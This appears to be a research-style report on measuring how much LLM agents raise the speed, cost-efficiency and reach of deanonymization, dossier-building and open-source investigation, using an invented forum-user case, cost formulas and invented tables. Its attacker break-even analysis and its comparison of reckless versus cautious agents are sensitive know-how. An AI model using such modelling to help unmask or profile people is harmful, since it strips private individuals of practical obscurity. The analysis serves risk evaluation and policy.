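# Measuring how much LLM agents add to deanonymization and open-source investigation

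## Deanonymization, open-source investigation and uplift

Deanonymization, also called re-identification, means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account to a named person, or to another account that the same person runs. It is part of the broader practice of open-source investigation (OSINT), which means answering a question by finding, combining and checking information that anyone can look up or buy. Journalists, police officers, fraud examiners and stalkers all do it.

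Computer scientists have known for decades that a few details can single a person out. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender together are enough to identify 87% of the US population, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Ordinary pseudonymous accounts mostly escaped such attacks. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) explain that the attacks needed either structured data or a lot of a skilled investigator's time, which investigators kept for high-value targets. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work from ordinary prose, and with a search tool they can also do much of the looking up. An AI system's marginal uplift is the change in results when someone adds it to whatever they already have.

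### Three tasks in one invented case

Suppose an account called Saltmarsh has posted on a beekeeping forum for four years. Its owner has never given her name or town, but she has complained about missing the last ferry, working night shifts in a hospital pharmacy and coming third in a honey show.

A reader who concludes that she works in a pharmacy and lives across the water from it has done attribute inference, which means working out a fact about a person from text or images that do not state it. The reader still doesn't know her name, but attribute inference can do harm without one. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2026) retells how the retailer Target used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and cotton balls. Most privacy laws rely on telling people what data a company collects and letting them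 accept or refuse. Those shoppers knew they had revealed what they liked to buy, but they had no chance to refuse the inference that they were pregnant.

Finding Saltmarsh's real name is deanonymization. Lermen and colleagues describe it as two steps, first profiling the anonymous person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity. Attribute inference produces the profile, but the match can fail even when the profile is correct, because it may fit forty people. Coming third at the honey show is more useful for matching than missing the ferry, since only one person came third and thousands miss ferries. The search can also run the other way, as when a stalker knows the woman and wants to find the account she writes under.

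Someone compiling a dossier starts with a person's name and looks for everything else, such as their address, relatives, former jobs and habits. This doesn't require an anonymous account. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model an attacker who typically begins with a full name and an affiliation and wants as many accurate and sensitive facts as possible. The typical mistake also differs from the one in deanonymization. Someone compiling a dossier can switch to a namesake without noticing, and every later fact is then about the wrong person. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), a study of a system that compiles dossiers on scholars, checked the system's choice of profile pages separately because an error there spreads to every publication and grant that follows.

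Chen and colleagues also sort personal facts by how much work it takes to get them. The easiest turn up in a keyword search. A reader must infer others from context within one source, and the hardest emerge only when someone combines several sources. American intelligence lawyers named this last case the mosaic effect because they worried that harmless unclassified fragments might together reveal a secret. Chen and colleagues pair each level with a technology: search engines for the easy facts, LLMs for the inferred ones, and agents for the mosaic. The pairing is a useful guide to which tool a task calls for, but human investigators have always been able to assemble mosaics without agents, though slowly.

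### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot without tools can use only the text the user pastes in and what it learned in training. Given Saltmarsh's posts, it may well infer the pharmacy and the ferry, but it cannot open a list of prizewinners. Any name it offers is either recalled from training or guessed, and the user can't easily tell which.

An agent is a language model that plans steps, uses tools such as web search, and acts on what they return. In the scholar study, the system sets an objective, searches five research databases and the web, reads the results and picks the next objective, for up to 25 turns. It then assembles a dossier from its running record of findings, and a separate critique stage flags gaps, duplicates, contradictions and weak sources. On the Saltmarsh case, an agent might guess the region, find that no ferry there fits the posts, and drop the guess.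 Dropping leads matters as much as searching, because investigators spend much of their day on leads that come to nothing, and an agent works through these without anyone's attention.

A person using a chatbot that can search falls between the two, and this arrangement is very common. The scholar study made it a separate comparison condition, alongside people searching without AI and the agent working alone. People in this condition used a chat assistant with web search and checked each suggestion against its source. A claim about "AI" is hard to interpret unless the condition is specified, because a person with a chat assistant still spends time on every lead, while a person who launches an agent may spend almost none.

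### Practical obscurity

Whether or not she ever thought about it, Saltmarsh's owner relied on public facts about her being too much work for anyone to find and combine. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity.

The term entered American law in 1989, in a Supreme Court case between the Department of Justice and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for a man's "rap sheet", its compiled list of his arrests, charges and convictions. The entries had been public at one place or another, but they dated from many different years and lay in different courthouses. According to a Salem Press encyclopedia article, the Court thought they would be very hard to locate and compile. It sided with the FBI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989),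 which advises government agencies, explains that a fact that is public somewhere can still carry a privacy interest, and that the Court found a strong one in "compiled computerized information".

European law has a related rule. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people may ask Google to remove certain results from searches on their names. The pages stay online but are harder to find. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) write of the economics of online privacy that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation."

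Courts have not applied the idea consistently. In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) criticize American judges for generally treating online information as public if any hypothetical person could find it. They propose a scale on which information is obscure to the extent that it lacks one or more of four things: visibility to search engines, access without a password or similar barrier, a link to an identified person, and enough clarity for an outsider to understand it. Saltmarsh's posts are searchable, open and clear, so they lack only the link to an identified person, which deanonymization supplies.

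Hartzog and Stutzman also define obscurity as a relation between two parties. A person is obscure *to an observer* who lacks the information needed to make sense of them, so a colleague may understand a post that a stranger can't. How much an agent appears to add therefore depends on the searcher it is compared with. A researcher who compares it with someone of unlimited patience will conclude that it adds nothing, just as a judge who asks whether such a person could find a fact will conclude that there was no privacy left to lose. But real searchers get tired. Hartzog and Evan Selinger argued in a piece carried by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2013) that effort puts off less committed people, even though determined and well-equipped ones can always get the information.

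People were already becoming easier to find before LLMs arrived. Data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information, have long offered ready-made dossiers. *Brokered Abuse* (2024), a book chapter on the stalking and harassment that this trade makes easier, describes a stalker who bought a home address for less than $2 in 2013. Anyone who leaves brokers out of the comparison will credit an agent with savings that brokers already offered.

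### Scoring an investigation

To score any of these tasks, a researcher needs ground truth, the independently known correct answer. This is hard to get for deanonymization because the people of interest are those whose names nobody knows. Lermen and colleagues mostly used two methods to get around this. In the first, they took accounts whose owners had publicly linked them to a real name, removed the identifying details and tested whether a system could restore the link. In the second, they split one person's posting history in two and asked the system to match the halves. Both methods provide certain answers, but the cases are somewhat unnatural. For example, people who publicly linked an account to their name may have been careless in other ways too.

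Dossiers are also hard to score because nobody has a complete list of the true facts about a person. In the scholar study, the researchers pooled what the agent and the human searchers had found, verified it, and scored each against the pool. A profile page that every searcher missed therefore does not count against any of them.

Once the answers are known, a few quantities describe the result. Precision is the share of the investigator's answers that are correct. A target is a person the test asks about, and recall is the share of findable targets that the investigator correctly identifies. Abstention means declining to name anyone when the evidence is too weak. The match rate is the share of targets who have a true match in the set being searched. If Saltmarsh's owner does not appear in a collection of professional profiles, the only correct response when searching it is to abstain. The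 table gives invented results for an agent that tries to identify the owners of 1,000 accounts.

| Invented test | Accounts with a true match | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Abstained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold agent, match rate 100% | 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 350 | 92% | 60% |
| Same agent, match rate 10% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 890 | 55% | 60% |
| Cautious agent, match rate 10% | 100 | 40 | 3 | 957 | 93% | 40% |

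The bold agent behaves identically in the top two rows. It names the right person for 60% of the accounts that have a match and a wrong person for 5% of them, and it names somebody for 5% of the accounts that have no match at all. Only the mix of accounts changes, and precision falls from 92% to 55%. Lermen and colleagues give the general relation. Write $\pi$ for the match rate, $R$ for recall, $w$ for the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong name, and $f$ for the share of unmatchable accounts that get any name:

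$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}$$

As $\pi$ shrinks, the last term in the denominator dominates, and false names for unfindable people far outnumber the correct ones. Lermen and colleagues fixed the match rate at 100% for most of their experiments and called this a best case. An investigator on the open web rarely knows the match rate.

The cautious agent misses a third of the correct names that the bold agent finds, but avoids nearly all of its wrong ones. Which agent is better depends on the user. A newspaper that might accuse an innocent person would want the cautious one, while a harasser with a thousand targets who doesn't care about naming the wrong people might prefer the bold one. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without precision, and results from human investigators who may answer "I don't know" are not comparable with results from those who must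 always give a name.

### New knowledge and faster combination

Biosecurity researchers also measure uplift, but they start from a different worry, that a model may stand in for an expert whom a would-be attacker could not otherwise consult. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a series of hard problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had LLMs and others had only the internet. Because written problems test only part of an expert's ability, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Laboratory work also takes hands-on skill that people struggle to put into words, and a novice without it may never succeed, however much time they spend.

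Investigation, by contrast, usually doesn't depend on secret information. The honey-show results and the forum are both public, so the investigator has to find them, notice that they belong together, and check that they don't belong to somebody else. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the signals their system uses, and that LLMs lower the cost. Where that cost was what protected people, an agent that finds nothing a detective would have missed, but costs a small fraction of the detective's fee, may expose far more people than one that finds slightly more at the same fee.

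The contrast is not sharp. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built sometimes used technical methods beyond web search, and a user who had never heard of those methods gains new know-how as well as time. Solove goes further, arguing that AI's real power is to find patterns that people do not see. This conflicts less with Lermen and colleagues than it seems to, because many of Solove's examples are statistical predictions of a trait from purchases or Facebook likes, which no person could make from one shopping basket, while Lermen and colleagues mostly deal with what people unintentionally reveal in writing. The three tasks here consist largely of the second kind of work, so speed, cost and combination are the main things to measure, with some allowance for technical skill.

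The word "uplift" does not settle how to measure them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026)

One set of guidelines lists conflicting uses of the term "uplift". The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term in relation to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the improvement of one model version over another. The guidelines also point out that many current capability thresholds refer to increasing human abilities without specifying whether the human in the baseline already has AI help.

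How much an agent adds to identifying Saltmarsh depends almost entirely on which human it is compared with. A retired detective might identify her in a weekend. A colleague from the pharmacy could do it in a minute without a computer, and most strangers would give up the same evening. An agent that identifies her in ten minutes therefore adds a great deal, a little or nothing, depending on who the human is, what tools they have and how long they are given.

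## How to define uplift when the gain is speed and combination

To measure how much an agent adds, a researcher has to test at least two conditions on the same targets and take the difference. Five conditions cover most investigations: a person with a search engine, a person with professional tools such as paid databases, a person with a chatbot, a person with an agent, and an agent working alone. The table groups the ten possible pairs by the question each pair answers.

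| Conditions compared | Question |
|---|---|
| Search engine and professional tools | What can a person gain by spending money, without any AI? |
| Search engine and chatbot | What does a chatbot add for an ordinary user? |
| Search engine and person with agent | What does an agent add for an ordinary user? |
| Professional tools and chatbot | Can a chatbot stand in for paid tools? |
| Professional tools and person with agent | What does an agent add for a professional who keeps the tools? |
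| Chatbot and person with agent | What does an agent add for someone who already uses AI? |
| Person with agent and agent alone | What does the person still contribute? |
| Agent alone and any person without an agent | Can the agent replace this person, and at what saving? |

These conditions are easy to get slightly wrong. If the agent can query a paid database and the person can't, the comparison also measures the effect of database access. Lermen and colleagues could not see inside the web search their agent relied on, so they could not easily separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. People in the group without AI may use it anyway, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists among the threats to such studies.

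### Assistance and replacement

Giving a person an agent changes one thing. Comparing an agent alone with a person alone changes two, because the researcher brings in the AI and takes away the person. Write $S_H$ for the success rate of the person alone, $S_A$ for the agent alone and $S_{HA}$ for the two together. Then

$$S_A - S_H = (S_{HA} - S_H) - (S_{HA} - S_A)$$

The left side is the effect of replacing the person with the agent. The first bracket is the effect of assisting the person, and the second is what the person still adds when the agent does the searching. If the person identifies 57% of targets, the agent 60% and the pair 75%, replacement raises the identification rate by 3 percentage points and assistance raises it by 18. The 3-point figure therefore leaves out most of the agent's uplift for a working detective.

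A detective with a strong hunch may do worse with an agent than without one, by rejecting its correct answers or trusting its wrong ones. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore distinguishes a "treatment effect", which can be negative, from "uplift", which implies an improvement. A researcher who looks only for improvement may miss the harm.

The right comparison depends on the user. A detective or a stalker with one target will probably work alongside the agent, so assistance is the right thing to measure. Someone who wants names for ten thousand accounts won't investigate each one personally, so for them the right thing to measure is replacement.

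### The cost-success curve

A success rate on its own depends on when the researcher stopped the clock. The cost-success curve $S(c)$ is the share of tasks that a condition solves correctly when it may spend at most $c$ on each, where $c$ counts either money or time. Write $S_0$ for the baseline condition and $S_1$ for the condition with AI, and let $c_0(s)$ and $c_1(s)$ be the lowest costs at which each reaches a success rate of $s$. The curves give two measures of uplift, the difference in success at equal cost and the ratio of costs at equal success:

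$$\Delta(c) = S_1(c) - S_0(c) \qquad\qquad \rho(s) = \frac{c_0(s)}{c_1(s)}$$

An agent might find nothing a person wouldn't eventually find, but make all the work $k$ times faster. An hour with the agent is then worth $k$ hours without it, so $S_1(c) = S_0(kc)$. The ratio of the time needed without the agent to the time needed with it is $k$ at every level of success. The difference in success is $S_0(kc) - S_0(c)$, which shrinks towards zero as the person gets more time, because the curve flattens once they have found nearly everyone who can be found.

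The next table uses an invented curve, $S_0(c) = 0.7\,(1 - e^{-c/10})$ with $c$ in hours, and a speed-up of $k = 20$. The curve levels off at 0.7 because we assume nobody can identify the remaining 30% of targets.

| Hours allowed per target | Person alone | Person with agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 44% | 41 points |
| 1 | 7% | 61% | 54 points |
| 10 | 44% | 70% | 26 points |
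| 40 | 69% | 70% | 1 point |

Researchers testing the same agent will report an uplift of one percentage point if they allow a working week per target and 54 points if they allow an hour. The agent saves the same proportion of the work in both cases. Reaching 44% takes ten hours without the agent and half an hour with it.

A generous time limit is useful because any difference that remains after everyone has had ample time can't be due to speed. If people with the agent reached 80% while people without it stayed at 70%, the extra ten points would be targets that ordinary searching can't find in any amount of time, and the cost ratio at 80% would be infinite. For someone like the owner of the Saltmarsh account, though, the first few hours of the curve matter more than the later ones, since hardly anyone would spend a week trying to identify her.

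In practice, the cost ratio can change with the success rate. An agent might be fifty times faster on easy targets and no faster on those that require a phone call, so the ratio means little without the success rate at which the researcher measured it. Many tests also record only one cost and one success rate per condition. If the agent costs less and succeeds more often than the person, dividing the person's cost by the agent's gives only a lower bound on the ratio at the person's success rate, because the agent could have matched that rate for less.

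A test made up of single look-ups can understate how much an agent adds to a case that requires combining facts. Suppose identifying Saltmarsh takes four facts from four different sources, and in an hour a person finds any one of them with probability 0.6 and an agent with probability 0.9, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the four searches are independent, the person finds all four $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$ of the time and the agent $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, a gap of 53 points. Researchers can check for this effect by sorting tasks by the number of sources they require. If the cost ratio rises with that number, the agent is doing more than looking things up quickly.

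### The cost of a correct answer

The curve counts correct answers but leaves out the work of telling them apart from wrong ones. To include it, take $N$ targets and spend $c$ searching for each. The investigator names someone for a share $a$ of them and abstains on the rest. Checking an answer costs $v$, and the precision is $P$. The total cost is $Nc + Nav$, the number of correct answers is $NaP$, and dividing one by the other gives

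$$K = \frac{c + a\,v}{a\,P}$$

When checking is free, $K$ reduces to a measure that Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Cost-of-Pass* for tasks such as mathematics problems. They divide the cost of one attempt by its chance of success, which gives the expected cost of retrying until an attempt succeeds. Retrying works less well when the target is a person. If Saltmarsh's owner left no trace under her real name, every attempt will fail, so $K$ is best understood as an average over many targets. Erol and colleagues also assume that a qualified expert almost always succeeds, so the human's cost is the price of the expert's time. That is reasonable when the expert resembles the people who wrote the answer key, but investigators often fail, so the human investigator needs separate values of $a$ and $P$.

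*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) also includes a checking term, adding to the cost-of-pass both the cost of human validation and the cost of doing the task by hand when the user gives up on the model. It assumes that each check costs ten cents. Confirming a stranger's identity takes longer, so the invented example below uses $20 per check as its main case.

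| | Agent | Person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search cost per target | $2.50 | $280 | 112 |
| Share of targets answered | 75% | 60% | |
| Precision | 90% | 95% | |
| Cost per correct answer, no checking | $3.70 | $491 | 133 |
| Cost per correct answer, $20 checks | $26 | $512 | 20 |
| Cost per correct answer, $200 checks | $226 | $702 | 3 |

The agent's search cost is within the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid to run their agent. Paleka and colleagues measured an 18-fold saving against professional investigators, so a ratio near 20 is also plausible.

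Checking shrinks the ratio because it adds a similar amount to both costs. About $22 of the agent's $26 pays for checks, so faster checking would help this user far more than cheaper models would. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. But even if the agent's search cost fell tenfold, to 25 cents, a correct answer would still cost almost $23.

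Someone who skips the checks gets the ratio of 133, along with one wrong name in every ten. Whether this is a good deal depends on who pays for the mistakes. For a newspaper that publishes without checking and loses $10,000 each time it accuses the wrong person, mistakes would add $1,111 to the agent's cost per correct answer and $526 to the person's. The person would then be cheaper, at about $1,018 per correct answer against the agent's $1,115. The low unchecked price is therefore available mainly to people who don't care whether they are right, such as harassers.

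The cost comparison also depends on the value placed on human time. *EULER* (2026), a study of a multi-agent system for mathematical research, includes expert review in the cost of each verified result. The system cost 1.03 times as much per result as a direct search when human time was valued at $100 an hour, 1.12 times at $200, and 1.21 times at $400, so much of the apparent gap depended on the wage chosen. The invented investigation is less sensitive to the wage, because halving it halves the cost of both the person's search and the checks. The ratio falls only from 20 to 17.

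*EULER* also leaves 552 hours of one-time development work out of the per-task cost. That work adds little per target for someone with ten thousand targets, but it could far exceed the savings for someone with one. Lermen and colleagues say their open-web agent needed hardly any development because existing agents could already do the task.

A third option is to have a person take over where the agent fails. The agent tries every target, its answers are checked, and the person gets the 32.5% it hasn't correctly identified. Because these cases are harder, we assume the person answers 30% of them instead of 60%, with the same precision. Together they identify 77% of all targets at an average of $144 per correct identification, compared with 67.5% at $26 for the agent alone. Each additional identification costs about $1,000. A police force might pay that to identify a murder suspect, but someone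 compiling a mailing list would use only the agent.

### The attacker's break-even point

Let $B$ be what a correct identification is worth to an attacker. Going after one target brings in $aPB$ on average and costs $c + av$, so it pays when

$$B > \frac{c + a\,v}{a\,P}$$

The right side is again the cost per correct answer. It is also the attacker's break-even point, the lowest value at which a target is worth investigating.

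With $20 checks, the agent lowers the break-even point from $512 to $26. On a forum where 100 accounts are worth more than $512 each to a blackmailer and 5,000 are worth more than $26, a blackmailer working by hand would pursue the 100 and identify 57. With the agent, the blackmailer would pursue all 5,000 and identify 3,375. The success rate rises by about ten percentage points and the cost falls about 20-fold, but the number of people identified rises 59-fold. Most of them, probably including Saltmarsh, would not have been worth the cost of identifying by hand.

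The 59-fold increase depends on how many people are worth between $26 and $512 to somebody. Neither measure of uplift includes that number, which is also hard to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the risk of cyberattacks as the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the harm done. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these factors for one scenario, discussed their reasons and estimated again. They disagreed much less about the chance of success than about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, on which the break-even argument relies.

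Murray and colleagues also distinguish "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, from "volume uplift", more attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. The first two fit deanonymization well enough, but target uplift there mostly means reaching people who are worth little to an attacker and have never thought about defending themselves.

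Attackers often have expenses beyond finding the name. A blackmailer also has to contact the victim, collect the money and avoid arrest. If this costs $1,000 per victim, the break-even points become $1,512 by hand and $1,026 with the agent, so a 20-fold reduction in search cost lowers the total by only about a third. The argument is strongest when an attacker needs only the name to do harm, as when a harasser publishes it.

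AI may reduce the later costs too. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, tested agents that run romance scams in a synthetic online environment and compared their cost with that of human workers in scam centres. The safeguards of frontier models held up, and very small models weren't capable enough, but moderately sized open-source models could do the work and cut the cost by more than 90%. A break-even estimate should therefore use the price and success rate of a model that the attacker can get to do the work, which may not be the best one on the market. It should also use the wages of the people the attacker would otherwise employ, which for a scam centre means its own workers' wages rather than detectives' rates.

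The break-even point may not matter for a determined stalker, because finding one particular woman was already worth more than $512 to him. But he may still gain a great deal from a $2.50 search if he can't afford a detective or can't find one willing to help.

### The dispute over marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relevant question about models whose weights anyone can download is marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. An analyst following the paper's method first describes the threat and the people behind it, then the existing risk and defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier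 studies of misuse and judged six of the analyses incomplete.

In an example from biology, Kapoor and colleagues note that a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. They cite two studies that found no significant gain from model access over internet access. Someone could argue similarly that agents add little marginal risk of deanonymization, because they use only facts that anyone can look up and that a skilled investigator could also find. Kapoor and colleagues don't make this argument, since deanonymization was not among the seven misuses they considered. Lermen and colleagues, and Paleka and colleagues, instead treat the cost of an investigation as the protection, whether or not the facts were public.

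The argument that an agent adds little when the information is already public doesn't transfer well from bioweapons to deanonymization. Someone who has read about a pathogen is still a long way from having a weapon, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the stronger barriers may come after the reading. For deanonymization, finding and combining the information is most of the job. Kapoor and colleagues' method also requires an account of existing defences. For Saltmarsh, the main defence is practical obscurity, the effort it takes to find and combine scattered information. An analyst who ignores how much an agent reduces that effort misses its effect on this defence.

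Kapoor and colleagues themselves count ease of use when they assess fake sexual images. People had been making these with Photoshop for years, but the researchers still concluded that open models pose considerable marginal risk, partly because the models made it much easier for non-experts to depict specific people. They could also point to real incidents, which makes their case stronger than one based on cost alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes price in its version of the test, under which a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". The forum and the honey-show results are accessible, but putting them together costs $280 a target, which is not cheap.

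The cost argument also has weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues, assessing a study of AI-written propaganda, accepted that models made the writing cheaper but objected that the study had not shown that there was demand for more propaganda or that the propaganda worked. They also thought distributing it, including maintaining fake accounts and evading moderators, probably costs more than writing it. The $1,000 of extra expenses in the blackmail example illustrates the same objection.

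Another weakness is that the agent may not be the cheapest alternative to a detective. Erol and colleagues define the gain from a new model as how much it reduces cost relative to the best option already available, human or machine. If a data broker sells a home address for $2 and an agent finds it for $3, the gain is zero, whatever a detective charges. But brokers mostly sell facts about people whose names the buyer already knows, so they are much less help to someone trying to find out who writes as Saltmarsh. The cost argument is weaker for simple facts about a named person and stronger for deanonymization and for dossiers that combine many sources.

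Careless account owners may also have made the tests too easy, and Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall could be an overestimate. Even with much lower recall, the agent in the example could still be cheaper than the person. If it answered only 7.5% of targets, with the same precision, a correct answer would cost $59, far below the person's $512. But more than nine in ten targets would remain unidentified. A low cost per correct answer therefore means that a mass search is affordable, but it is a poor measure of the danger to any one person in it.

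To settle the matter, either side would need to know whether attackers are using the cheaper searches, and on whom. Pointing to public sources or to a cost ratio is not enough. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations still don't make even the simpler comparison, which is to measure models systematically against existing tools.

The difficulty of defence is a reason to define uplift by reduced cost. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders can run the same tools and fix what they find. Saltmarsh's owner could also run an agent on herself, but she can't easily fix four years of posts that other people may have copied. Lermen and colleagues note that for structured data, such as film ratings, generally the only effective protection has been not to release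 it. A forum that did the same would have to withhold the posts people go there to read.

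## How investigators work, and where AI has entered their work

An investigation has stages, and an agent that speeds up one may not speed up the others. The examples so far treated each investigation as a single block of hours. Most of what researchers know about the stages comes from interviews and field studies, in which investigators describe their work but rarely time it.

### From question to report

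For *Compete, Collaborate, Investigate* (2022), Belghith, Venkatagiri and Luther interviewed 14 expert investigators, including journalists, security consultants and intelligence analysts. The interviews took place between October 2020 and January 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Organisers of investigations begin with a plan that covers the question, the risks, the client's expectations, and whether the team has the right languages and technical skills. The amount of work depends largely on the question. For example, finding out whether Saltmarsh's owner works at one particular hospital is a much smaller job than finding out who she is.

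Investigators then collect material and use each finding to decide where to look next. A complaint about a ferry can narrow the search to a stretch of coast, which in turn narrows down the honey shows that might matter. An investigative journalist told Belghith and colleagues that following such a chain was addictive and that it was easy to go down "so many rabbit holes". The same journalist thought that people working alone miss a lot of information. One organisation in the study asks its members to attack one another's analyses. A test whose human baseline is one person working alone leaves out this help.

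Verification comes next, and many experts consider it central to the job. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025), in *The rise of open-source intelligence*, reviewed the literature and held a one-day workshop with 15 security experts. They report a broad consensus that validating and analysing information turns it into intelligence. For example, reposting a photograph of a destroyed tank only passes on information, while an investigator would check where the picture came from and work out what it means for the war. Mistakes at this stage can hurt uninvolved people. Amateurs publicly named the wrong people after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 and again after the storming of the US Capitol in 2021.

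Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi also argue that the abundance of public data has not made intelligence work possible for everyone, because the work still takes expertise, analysis and coordination. An agent might supply some of that expertise. If novices with an agent performed nearly as well as experts without one, the argument would be much weaker.

Professionals also follow rules that slow them down. The experts whom Belghith and colleagues interviewed value openness about their methods, avoid deception, and only observe, without making contact. Police officers must collect material in a way a court will accept. A stalker can ignore these rules and doesn't need to write a report. The hours a professional spends may therefore overstate how long the same search would take a stalker, and a professional who won't trick anyone will also fail to identify some targets that a con artist could.

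### Which stages are slow

*OSINT Research Studios* (Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther, 2024) cites earlier research in which investigators spent most of their time on discovery and verification. Belghith and colleagues also found that these stages cause the most trouble, because there is so much material to get through. In *OSINT Clinic* (2024), a study of teams that used open sources to look for security weaknesses, participants spent a lot of time summarising and sorting their finds and discarding irrelevant ones.

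Investigators probably spend little of this time waiting for tools. *A Framework for Embedding Generative and Agentic AI in Open Source Intelligence*, by Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, lists 14 tools and data services for online investigation, and nearly all of them respond within seconds or minutes. The hours must go mainly into deciding what to look up and reading the results. Language models read quickly, so they could most obviously save time by sorting those results. Deciding whether two records describe the same woman, or whether the evidence is strong enough to name her, takes judgement, which faster reading doesn't necessarily improve.

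The slow stages limit what any tool can save. Suppose stage $i$ takes a share $f_i$ of the total time and AI makes that stage $k_i$ times faster. The whole investigation then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / k_i}$$

Speeding up only part of a job limits the overall gain, because the rest takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In an invented example, collection and sorting take 60% of an investigator's time, verification 30% and reporting 10%. An agent that collects and sorts 20 times faster makes the whole job only 2.3 times faster. If AI also writes the report 20 times faster, the whole job becomes 3.0 times faster. Doubling the speed of verification instead of speeding up reporting would make it 3.6 times faster. A harasser who neither verifies nor writes reports would work the full 20 times faster.

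### Missing-person competitions

Some of the few figures on how much effort investigations take come from competitions run by Trace Labs, a non-profit, in which teams of up to four people look for information about real missing persons. LinuxSecurity's *Australia's Inaugural Hackathon for Finding Missing Persons Using OSINT* reports that more than 350 people at the country's first such event worked on 12 cases for six hours and produced 100 leads every ten minutes. If that rate held throughout, they produced 3,600 leads in about 2,100 person-hours, or one for every 35 minutes of one person's work. Each case took about 175 person-hours on average. The U.S. Army's *'Doing Great Things' 100CST* describes an eight-hour event in which more than 200 people submitted thousands of links.

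These leads are hard to compare with an agent's answers. A volunteer coach checks that each lead is relevant to the case before accepting it. But Brent L., who heads the reporting team, writes in *Behind the Scenes of Trace Labs Reporting* (2025) that organisers rarely hear how a case ends, so they usually don't know whether a lead helped to find anyone. The organisers also leave out people with a small digital footprint, so the remaining cases are easier than average. Contestants win by submitting as many leads as possible, and one expert interviewed by Belghith and colleagues warned that anyone using those methods in a real investigation would "absolutely fail".

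AI entered this work at the reporting stage. At the November 2025 event, contestants produced 2,947 accepted data points about four missing people. The reporting team had an AI system remove the duplicates, sort the rest and summarise the most valuable. Each report took about two to five hours. Analysts found that the day and month were swapped in some dates, which could have misled the police. Brent L. is sure that the reports would have taken far longer without AI, but he doesn't say how long a report takes to write by hand, so the event's only evidence of uplift is his informed opinion.

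Even a large time saving on reports might reduce the total time only slightly. Suppose each report would have taken 20 to 50 hours by hand. If the search took 175 hours, as in Australia, the AI would have cut the total by only 9% to 20%.

Trained volunteers are also an alternative to AI. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues spent a semester training 30 students, who then helped five professional investigators with tasks from real cases. The professionals praised the students' speed, the quality of their work and how well they adapted to feedback, but the evaluation was qualitative. The researchers also cite an experiment on difficult web searches in which every kind of training improved crowd workers' results, and examples from experts raised accuracy the most. A short course might therefore give an untrained person some of what an agent adds.

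### The tools professionals already have

Besides search engines, professional investigators use people-search databases, which collect addresses, phone numbers and other records about named people. They also use face search, which compares a photograph with a large collection of images from the web, and username lookup, which checks whether the same username appears on other sites.

Police often combine such tools. Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026) retells a report by the news site 404 Media, which relied on an investigator's affidavit. The investigator checked a suspect's phone number in CLEAR, a commercial database from Thomson Reuters, and ran images of his face through Clearview AI, a face-search service. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) reports that the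 US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six face-recognition accounts for missing-person investigations. In July 2026, 404 Media obtained a leaked document about the tools available to US immigration officers. According to Cushing and Masnick of the blog Techdirt, these include smartphone location data, face-recognition apps and tools for staying anonymous online.

A detective with a clear photograph of the target might get a likely name from one face search, and an agent would then have little to add. The same tools help much less in finding Saltmarsh's owner, because she posted no photograph and username lookup works only if she has used the name elsewhere. An agent's uplift over a well-equipped professional can therefore vary widely between targets, even when the professional's tools stay the same. A baseline that omits either these tools or data brokers would be too weak.

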